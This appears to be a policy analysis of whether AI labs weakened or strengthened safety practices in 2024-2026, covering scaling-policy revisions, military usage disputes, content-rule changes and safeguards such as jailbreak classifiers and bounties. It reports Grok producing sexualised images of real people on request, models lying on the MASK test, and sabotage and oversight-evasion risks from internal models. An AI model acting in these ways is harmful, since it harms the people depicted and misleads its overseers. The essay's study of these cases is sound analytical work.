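The last row describes the situation in which people most fear a race to the bottom, and the policy leaves Anthropic free to choose what to do in it. That situation may also be the most likely, because leads are now so short. xAI's apparent lack of a safety team would not by itself release Anthropic from the commitment in the second row, because xAI counts only if it has a highly capable model or will soon have one.

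Anthropic points out that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. Any company can do that without a policy, so this freedom adds nothing to the commitment. A commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

Rivals would struggle to check whether Anthropic was keeping even the conditional pledge. They would need to know whether it had a highly capable model in-house, how strong its safeguards were and what it believed about everyone else's progress. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Rivals would see only the public version, which may omit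 sensitive details.

If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors. It could therefore help establish whether competition caused a decision, and such documents are rarely available elsewhere.

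### Clauses that wait for one another

Clauses of this kind can lower standards in two ways. The more obvious is that one company releases a poorly protected model, and others with similar models then relax their own protections without breaking any promise. The first company need not have a framework. This resembles Polborn's result that the most reckless competitor determines which outcomes are possible.

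The other route doesn't require any company to lower its standards first. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend roughly level 4 security for a model that can fully automate AI research, on a scale by the research organisation RAND for protecting models from theft. Google DeepMind says the whole field "must" take this on. Anthropic lists it among the recommendations it cannot commit to following alone. Suppose both companies reach that capability with level 3 security. Google DeepMind could call its protection adequate because it matches Anthropic's, and Anthropic has promised level 4 only if others provide it or Anthropic has a clear lead. Both companies would then be below the standard they recommend, even though neither had reduced its security.

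The reasoning behind such clauses is stronger for some dangers than for others. If one public model will readily help to design a weapon, an attacker can use that model, and a second careless model adds little risk. A model that acts against its developer is a separate danger at each company, so a rival's carelessness does not make a company's own accident less likely. If a careful company has a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous accident and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance, the combined risk is about 6 per cent. If the careful company becomes equally careless, the combined risk rises to almost 10 per cent.

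Google DeepMind's framework largely reflects this distinction. It lists rivals' safeguards as a consideration for misuse but not for misalignment, although it allows the comparison for security against theft. For models that might automate AI research, where the danger of an accident is greatest, Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its competitors. Anthropic fears that a less careful company would get ahead, a concern that applies whether or not the risks overlap.

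Conditional promises can also raise standards. If every leading company promised to match the others' strong safeguards, and each could see that the others had them, none would fall behind by keeping them. But the companies could keep the same promises if they all had weak safeguards. To move from weak safeguards to strong ones, one company has to go first or outsiders have to verify what each company is doing.

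### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also interpret its framework generously instead of changing it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, claims that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this rating, and that OpenAI released the model without them (Gallagher). OpenAI begins its safety report by saying it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

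OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, which it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. On OpenAI's reading, a model might have this capability without triggering the safeguards, because the company cannot reliably detect it. No independent body had the authority to decide which reading was correct before release.

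Google and xAI faced related complaints. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked for new risk tests, a spokesperson said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests applied, then added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model.

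xAI had set a precise limit, which is what the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want from the other companies. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, explaining that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A number is easier to check than a phrase such as "acceptable risk", but xAI still decided when it counted.

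None of these cases includes direct evidence of motive. Gallagher attributes them to commercial pressure in general, and a company with no close rival could also want to avoid the cost of a safeguard or a delay.

### What the revisions added

The revisions that weakened the promises to stop also gave companies more to examine and report. Much of the new material concerns internal deployment, which the early frameworks covered poorly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version "much better" on misalignment during internal use, but considers its proposed safeguards inadequate and too vague to be much of a commitment. Google DeepMind now assesses risky internal uses, such as automating AI research, once a model might be able to evade basic oversight. It also now recommends stronger protection against theft for models able to help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.

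Meta added loss of control to the dangers its framework covers and said it would, where appropriate, give authorities summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous", which is a fair description of its scope.

Anthropic must now show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version concealed something important. About once a year, it will commission outsiders to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. It must get a full outside review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk.

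The companies probably made some of these additions more because of the law than because of competition, since they were updating their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the law does not necessarily bind them to their most demanding promises. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes in May, five months after Anthropic did the same, and kept practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Gallagher describes Anthropic's legal document as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor could therefore find that Anthropic had complied fully with its legal framework without learning whether it would ever pause.

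## Rules on what the models may be used for

Safety frameworks cover a few extreme dangers, and companies have two other kinds of rule for everything else. A usage policy is part of the contract with customers and limits what they may do with a model, such as using it to guide weapons or run political campaigns. Companies enforce it mainly by monitoring accounts and closing those that break the rules. A content policy covers what the model will produce, such as whether it will generate nude images of celebrities. Companies enforce it mainly by training models to refuse and by filtering their outputs.

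A company can loosen either kind of rule without doing less work on catastrophic risk. If it lets its chatbot write erotic fiction, the same staff can still run the same tests of whether the chatbot helps with biological weapons. But a company can lose large customers over its usage policies, so they give a rare view of how it treats its rules under pressure from a customer or a rival.

### Opening the door to the military

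Four American companies made room for military work between 2024 and early 2025.

| Company | Date | Earlier rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 January 2024 | Ban on "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Dropped "military and warfare"; kept a ban on using its service to develop or use weapons |
| Meta | 4 November 2024 | Ban on military use of its Llama models | Exception for American national-security agencies and their contractors |
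| Google | 4 February 2025 | Promise not to build weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms | Removed the list of forbidden applications; promised human oversight and respect for international law |
| Anthropic | From 2024 | One usage policy for all customers | Looser terms for government work, with some bans kept |

The Intercept (2024) reported that OpenAI had quietly deleted its ban. According to The Decoder, a spokesperson said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. OpenAI also told Verdict that it was already working on software security with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the new language was vague and did not make clear how OpenAI would enforce it. The same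 rewrite tightened other rules. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) lists new prohibitions for developers, including one on collecting sensitive identifiers from their users.

Meta relaxed its ban on military use of Llama three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on the model. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that America and its allies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. Because anyone could download Llama, the old ban had mainly restricted users who chose to follow it.

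Google had made its promise in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. When the company withdrew the promise, Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, said the change erased years of work by people inside and outside the company.

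| Change | Matching a rival | Government demand | Political climate | Old rule too strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Weak: GPT-4 was still well ahead | Strong: DARPA was already a partner | Weak: a year before Trump returned to office | Some: the ban could have covered defensive work |
| Meta, 2024 | Some: OpenAI had moved first, and China was using Llama | Strong: agencies and contractors were the beneficiaries | Weak: the change came a day before the election | Some: the ban had not stopped China |
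| Google, 2025 | Strong: its main rivals were already open to such work | Strong | Some: two weeks into Trump's term | Weak: the promise left room for other military work |
| Anthropic, from 2024 | Some: OpenAI had moved first | Strong: agencies wanted Claude for intelligence work | Weak at first | Some: ordinary terms ruled out legitimate intelligence work |

Google's explanation comes closest to describing a race, but it refers at least partly to competition with China. A race between countries could continue even if the American companies agreed on a common rule.

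### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it was the first frontier company to put models on the U.S. government's classified networks. In July 2025 it won an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these terms and most of what followed as undisputed facts.

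In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) considered current AI too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human, although he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, so a promise to obey it would not have met his objection. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

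The department's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Much of the dispute was about who should decide which uses to allow. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that officials thought it unworkable to argue over individual uses with a supplier.

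On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He called its concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that the military needs it.

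Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. It listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes a contract clause allowing "all lawful purposes". To help protect its red lines, the company planned to run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and not to install them on devices such as drones.

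In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI argued that this was safer than the approach of other labs, which had removed guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports that OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

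Critics doubted that the red lines were binding. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Decoder noted how broad the phrase "all lawful purposes" is. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater". The technical controls could still matter, because OpenAI would see misuse, whereas Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI would act on what it saw.

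On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from eight companies on classified networks. The companies included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the agreed standard is "lawful operational use". Claude had previously been the only model on the classified networks, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald.

This resembles the contest between American states that Brandeis described, in that rival suppliers made Hegseth's threat credible, but here the customer set the standard. In January Hegseth had ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so a company could not win the work by offering slightly stricter terms than its rivals. Without any rivals, Anthropic would have been in a stronger bargaining position, though the government could still have tried to compel it. Government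 demand is the main explanation, and competition made it harder to resist. There was also political hostility, with Trump calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Over-refusal explains little, since the department had raised no security concern about the two bans before the negotiations.

Anthropic kept its rule despite the financial cost. It gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its revenue nevertheless kept growing fast. More than 100 Google workers asked for the same limits on Gemini, Fortune (2026) reported, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

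### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department had kept negotiating after the designation, when an under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote that the two sides were "very close".

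On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It didn't dispute Lin's conclusions but said a supply-chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The military may keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

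The judges also saw the restrictions differently. Lin treated the military usage policy as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or alter a model once the department had installed it. The majority in Washington stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and feared the company might design the model to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. On the majority's reasoning, a supplier could be excluded for building in a refusal even if it disclosed the refusal.

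The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed similar rulings before. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

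The two sides still disagree about what Anthropic forbids. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have meant older terms, since Lin found that Anthropic insisted on only two restrictions in the talks.

### Fewer refusals

Content rules loosened over the same period. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Under the February 2025 version, they should discuss controversial subjects from several perspectives instead of avoiding them, which OpenAI called "intellectual freedom". Trump's allies had been accusing chatbots of left-wing bias, but OpenAI told TechCrunch that the change reflected its long-held belief in giving users more control.

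A month later OpenAI relaxed its rules on images. ChatGPT could now depict public figures unless they opted out, and could show hateful symbols in educational settings. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company was moving from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm. Anthropic was also reducing refusals, and said in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45 per cent fewer unnecessary refusals than the previous model. Correcting earlier strictness is therefore a good explanation for these changes, but it is hard to separate from rivalry, because a chatbot that refuses harmless requests loses users to one that answers them.

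Adult content is a clearer case of commercial temptation. In August 2025 Sam Altman said that leaving a "sex bot avatar" out of ChatGPT was an example of putting users' interests ahead of growth. xAI had launched a flirtatious animated companion the month before. In October Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, now had better tools to protect them, and should "treat adult users like adults". Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, replied in the New York Times that the company should prove it had reduced those problems before asking for trust. OpenAI postponed the launch, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. Competition may have prompted the plan, but it was not enough to make OpenAI go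 through with it.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked in its Preparedness Framework, a change that did narrow its work on extreme risks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Fortune that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. A company can punish the propagandists it catches under a usage policy, but that doesn't tell it how much better its next model will be at propaganda.

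Meta's best-known change was to its rules for posts on Facebook and Instagram, not AI models. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme, allowed harsher language about immigration and gender, and limited automatic enforcement to the most serious violations. Mark Zuckerberg called the recent election a "cultural tipping point" and admitted that Meta would catch less of the harmful material. The company estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of its removals might have been mistakes. Its Oversight Board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily.

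### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking xAI's Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often complied and published the results as replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

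xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic images of real people. The failure was in what the model would produce. A written rule gave the victims no protection while Grok was willing to break it at a stranger's request. Here the looser practice plainly led to more harm.

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tool on its platform to paying users, which critics said turned the abuse into a premium service. Five days later, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had suspended access to Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. California and the European Commission also began investigations that month. Musk said that critics wanted an excuse for censorship and that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok.

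xAI had sold permissiveness as an advantage, with a "spicy" setting for images and video. In a race to the bottom, its main rivals would have followed. None announced a similar change, although Wired had reported in December that users could also coax images of women in bikinis out of Gemini and ChatGPT, against both companies' rules.

| Content change | Matching a rival | Government demand | Political climate | Correcting over-refusal |
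|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec and image rules | Plausible: xAI advertised fewer refusals | No sign | Plausible, though OpenAI denied it | Strong |
| OpenAI's plan for adult content | Plausible: xAI already offered it | No sign | Weak | Some: the rules limited all adults to protect a few |
| OpenAI's removal of persuasion | Possible: the same revision added a competitor clause | No sign | Possible: work on disinformation had become contentious | Does not apply to a test |
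| Meta's moderation | Some: it copied X's system of notes written by users | Some: politicians had complained of censorship | Strong: Zuckerberg cited the election | Some: Meta admitted many mistakes |
| Grok's images | Weak: xAI went further than its rivals | None: governments intervened against it | Some: Musk framed limits as censorship | Weak: the refusals it lacked were justified |

### Rules that became stricter

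The companies also added restrictions in these years, above all for teenagers.

| Company | Date | New restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2025 | More explicit bans on developing biological and other weapons and on breaking into computers |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | No service for companies with majority Chinese ownership |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Parental controls for teenagers' accounts, with alerts about possible self-harm |
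| OpenAI | January 2026 | Automatic estimates of age, with stricter content rules for probable minors |
| Meta | August 2025 | No chatbot conversations with teenagers about self-harm or romance |
| Meta | January 2026 | Suspension of teenagers' access to its AI characters |

Anthropic's September revision tightened some rules but narrowed a broad ban on political content to deceptive or disruptive uses. Amodei says cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. Geopolitics helps explain that choice, but a company willing to drop any rule for a sale would not have made it. In addition to the written bans, labs added technical filters against biological and cyber misuse.

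Each company introduced its protections for teenagers after a scandal of its own. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The same month Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were wrong and removed them. In September the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from both companies, and in October California passed a law on companion chatbots. Competition did not prevent the new controls, even though they made the products less convenient for some of their keenest users. However, the timing suggests that lawsuits and regulators prompted the controls more than a race to the top did.

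## Safeguards added while competition grew

The companies tightened their rules for teenagers only after scandals and lawsuits. Better evidence against a general decline comes from costly safeguards that they added before any known disaster, while competing closely with rivals. Most of these protect outsiders from weapons or cyberattacks. Customers have little reason to pay for that protection, so a race to the bottom should weaken these safeguards early.

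### Filters against biological weapons

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out.

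The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that block dangerous material. They read each request, and each answer as the main model writes it. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and harmless uses and generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, because making a weapon requires long and repeated help, whereas a single fact such as the formula for sarin is easy to find elsewhere. Slower monitors check conversations afterwards, and vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get exemptions.

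ASL-3 also covers theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model's weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are such large files, the limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. To use invented numbers, copying 2 terabytes at 1 megabyte per second would take 23 days. That same month, however, Anthropic dropped the requirement that this level of security withstand sophisticated insiders.

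The classifiers are one of the few safeguards whose overhead has been published. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an early version added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2025, so a 23.7 per cent increase in that spending would have cost about $240 million. The actual cost was probably much lower, because the classifiers guarded only the most capable model.

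The computation these safeguards needed then fell quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that judges each answer together with the request. It resisted attacks better than the older system but used about 50 per cent more computation. The researchers then added a lightweight first check, which reuses calculations the main model has already made and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation. This cut computation by a factor of 40 and flagged only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a universal jailbreak that drew out detailed answers to all the target questions.

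If the older systems in the two papers cost about the same, the new overhead is just under 1 per cent, or roughly $9 million on the same $1.02 billion. Spending on this safeguard could therefore have fallen by 96 per cent while the protection improved, and anyone comparing budgets would have seen a steep decline.

Anthropic also pays outsiders to defeat the classifiers. It ran a trial of this "bug bounty" with the security company HackerOne before Opus 4 came out, then made it permanent. A bounty gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it instead of selling it, and lets the company keep testing the classifiers after release. OpenAI has a similar programme for its biology safeguards, and the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks.

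### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI took a similar step eight weeks after ASL-3. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and rated it High for biological and chemical risk. A High rating means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could give such help and was acting as a precaution.

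Under OpenAI's framework, the rating requires stricter protection against misuse and theft. *GPT Agent is standing by* reproduces the company's list of safeguards, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests, always-on classifiers, monitors that follow the model's reasoning, and procedures for acting against offenders. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) notes that the launch came amid growing competition to build such agents. A company cutting safety to win that competition could have cited the lack of definitive evidence and chosen the lower rating.

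The blog post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that ChatGPT Agent scored about the same as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI nonetheless gave Agent a higher risk rating. Either OpenAI had become more cautious, or it had been selling o3 for three months with inadequate safeguards.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August 2025. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex its first High rating for cybersecurity, and that release led to the dispute over missing safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* rates that month's models High in biology and cybersecurity, but below High in AI self-improvement.

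Both companies thus acted as if a model had crossed the threshold when they were unsure, at a time when crossing it meant adding filters and security. Anthropic was less willing to accept that rule in 2026, when crossing a threshold might have meant stopping work. How cautious a company can be seems to depend a good deal on what it must do once a model crosses a threshold.

### Cooperation between rivals

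In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to cooperate with misuse. Publishing the first finding went slightly against Anthropic's commercial interest, because the company markets itself on safety.

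The exercise otherwise required little sacrifice. The models were already on sale, so the tests delayed no launch and put no revenue at risk. The tests show that close rivals can inspect each other's work, which is useful for any agreement that depends on verification. They are weaker evidence of what either company would give up for safety.

The Frontier Model Forum provides a more permanent channel. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information voluntarily. Few details of how the sharing works are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member that learns of a serious jailbreak warns the others within hours, or at all.

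One practical result is that Anthropic drew on a meeting of biosecurity experts organised by the Forum when deciding which threats ASL-3 should defend against. According to Anthropic, the Forum announced plans in 2026 to extend its information-sharing beyond its members. That could matter more than another agreement among the six, because Felstead's list doesn't include xAI, Mistral or the Chinese companies.

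### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision not to sell its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public was probably the most expensive act of restraint in this period. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies that would use it to find and repair flaws in important software, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software. It promised participants and others $100 million in usage credits, valued at list prices, so providing them would cost the company less. It also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

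Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers for hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. When a classifier detects a risky request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that this happens in less than 5 per cent of sessions. A rate near 5 per cent would inconvenience users much more than the 0.05 per cent for the biology classifiers, partly because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions about software. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

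The nine weeks between the two dates were longer than the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index, which is about seven weeks. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that frontier models lose their value within months, which leaves little time to earn back what they cost. Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially. The company also had no comfortable lead. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 was widely considered equal to Claude Opus 4.7, the best model Anthropic was then selling to the general public.

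OpenAI followed within a week but gave up less, because it had been selling the ordinary GPT-5.4 since March. On 14 April it offered a version with stronger hacking abilities to vetted users only. By June, only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners had unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

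### Other reasons to limit a release

Many people doubted that safety was Anthropic's only motive. The Economist's *Release tension* (2026) describes several commercial advantages to limiting access to a model. Rivals without access cannot copy the model by training on its answers. A company short of chips can admit customers as capacity allows. Makers of independent coding tools cannot build on the model, so some customers may switch to the lab's own tools. Exclusivity also attracts attention. The board of one Asian bank summoned its chief executive to ask how the bank could get into Project Glasswing.

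The argument about capacity has the best evidence. In a draft announcement it published by accident, Anthropic called Mythos very expensive to serve and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch*. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Fable 5, the general release, was much cheaper at $10 and $50, as one would expect from the draft. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports Anthropic's answer that it had restricted the model purely for safety.

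In June, Anthropic kept the less restricted of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for approved users. Scarce chips do not explain this decision, since the two share one underlying model and presumably cost about the same to run. Anthropic divided access according to the risk of misuse. Limited capacity probably contributed to the limits in April, but safety is a much better explanation for the limits that remained.

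*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts that Sam Altman called Anthropic's warnings "incredible marketing" and compared them to announcing a bomb and then selling shelters. A warning can be good advertising and also true. If caution attracts customers, the market is rewarding safety, as supporters of a race to the top expect, but it is also rewarding companies for looking cautious.

Commercial pressure may also have shortened the restriction. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) points out that the release came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale. Anthropic says it had become confident in its new safeguards, but the jailbreak that led to the government's order three days later suggests that this confidence was at least slightly premature.

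### How far the measures spread

| Measure | Who started it | Who else had it by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against help with biological weapons | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI; xAI, with simpler filters on requests |
| Bounties for defeating safeguards against catastrophic misuse | Anthropic, by May 2025 | OpenAI, Meta |
| Agreement to share safety information | Frontier Model Forum, March 2025 | Its six members |
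| Strongest hacking functions for vetted users only | Anthropic and OpenAI, by April 2026 | No other clear case |
| Agreed tests of a rival's models | OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2025 | No other known pair |
| Withholding a flagship model from the public by choice | Anthropic, April 2026 | Nobody |

Google DeepMind is hard to classify because its framework calls for safeguards like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but in the 2025 transparency index it earned only half as many points as they did for disclosing its safeguards.

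Misuse classifiers and bounties had become fairly common among the leading American companies by mid-2026. Two companies restricted access to hacking functions, and only one had held back its main product without a government request. Cheaper measures generally spread further. Companies that sell access to a closed model can also add a classifier much more easily than those that publish their weights, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier.

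### Copying, keeping pace and loss of control

Anthropic regards the spread of classifiers as a success of its attempt to start a race to the top. The order of events fits that claim. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described the company's plans four weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and OpenAI's own classifiers were running a month later. But both companies had promised such safeguards in their 2023 frameworks, and their models approached the dangerous level at about the same time, so they might have acted in the same summer even without watching each other. The evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic is somewhat stronger for hacking functions, where OpenAI's restricted model came a week after Anthropic's.

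The safeguards may only have kept pace with more dangerous models, which is what the safety frameworks were designed to achieve. Earlier models were safe mainly because they could not do much harm. By OpenAI's own account, ChatGPT agent was its first product whose safety depended on safeguards. Suppose an unprotected model could help 1 in 100 would-be attackers one year and 10 in 100 the next, but new filters stop 9 of those 10. The public would face the same risk as before, even though the company had done much more work.

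Nobody has measured whether the real safeguards did better or worse than that. The UK's AI Security Institute needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so the margin may be small. Free models also limit how long any filter helps. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed Google's best model by about seven months in general ability, and if dangerous abilities spread as quickly, a classifier at a leading lab mostly delays access to them. Still, keeping pace while rivals are close is inconsistent with the strict form of a race to the bottom, in which companies would have let these protections lapse or never built them.

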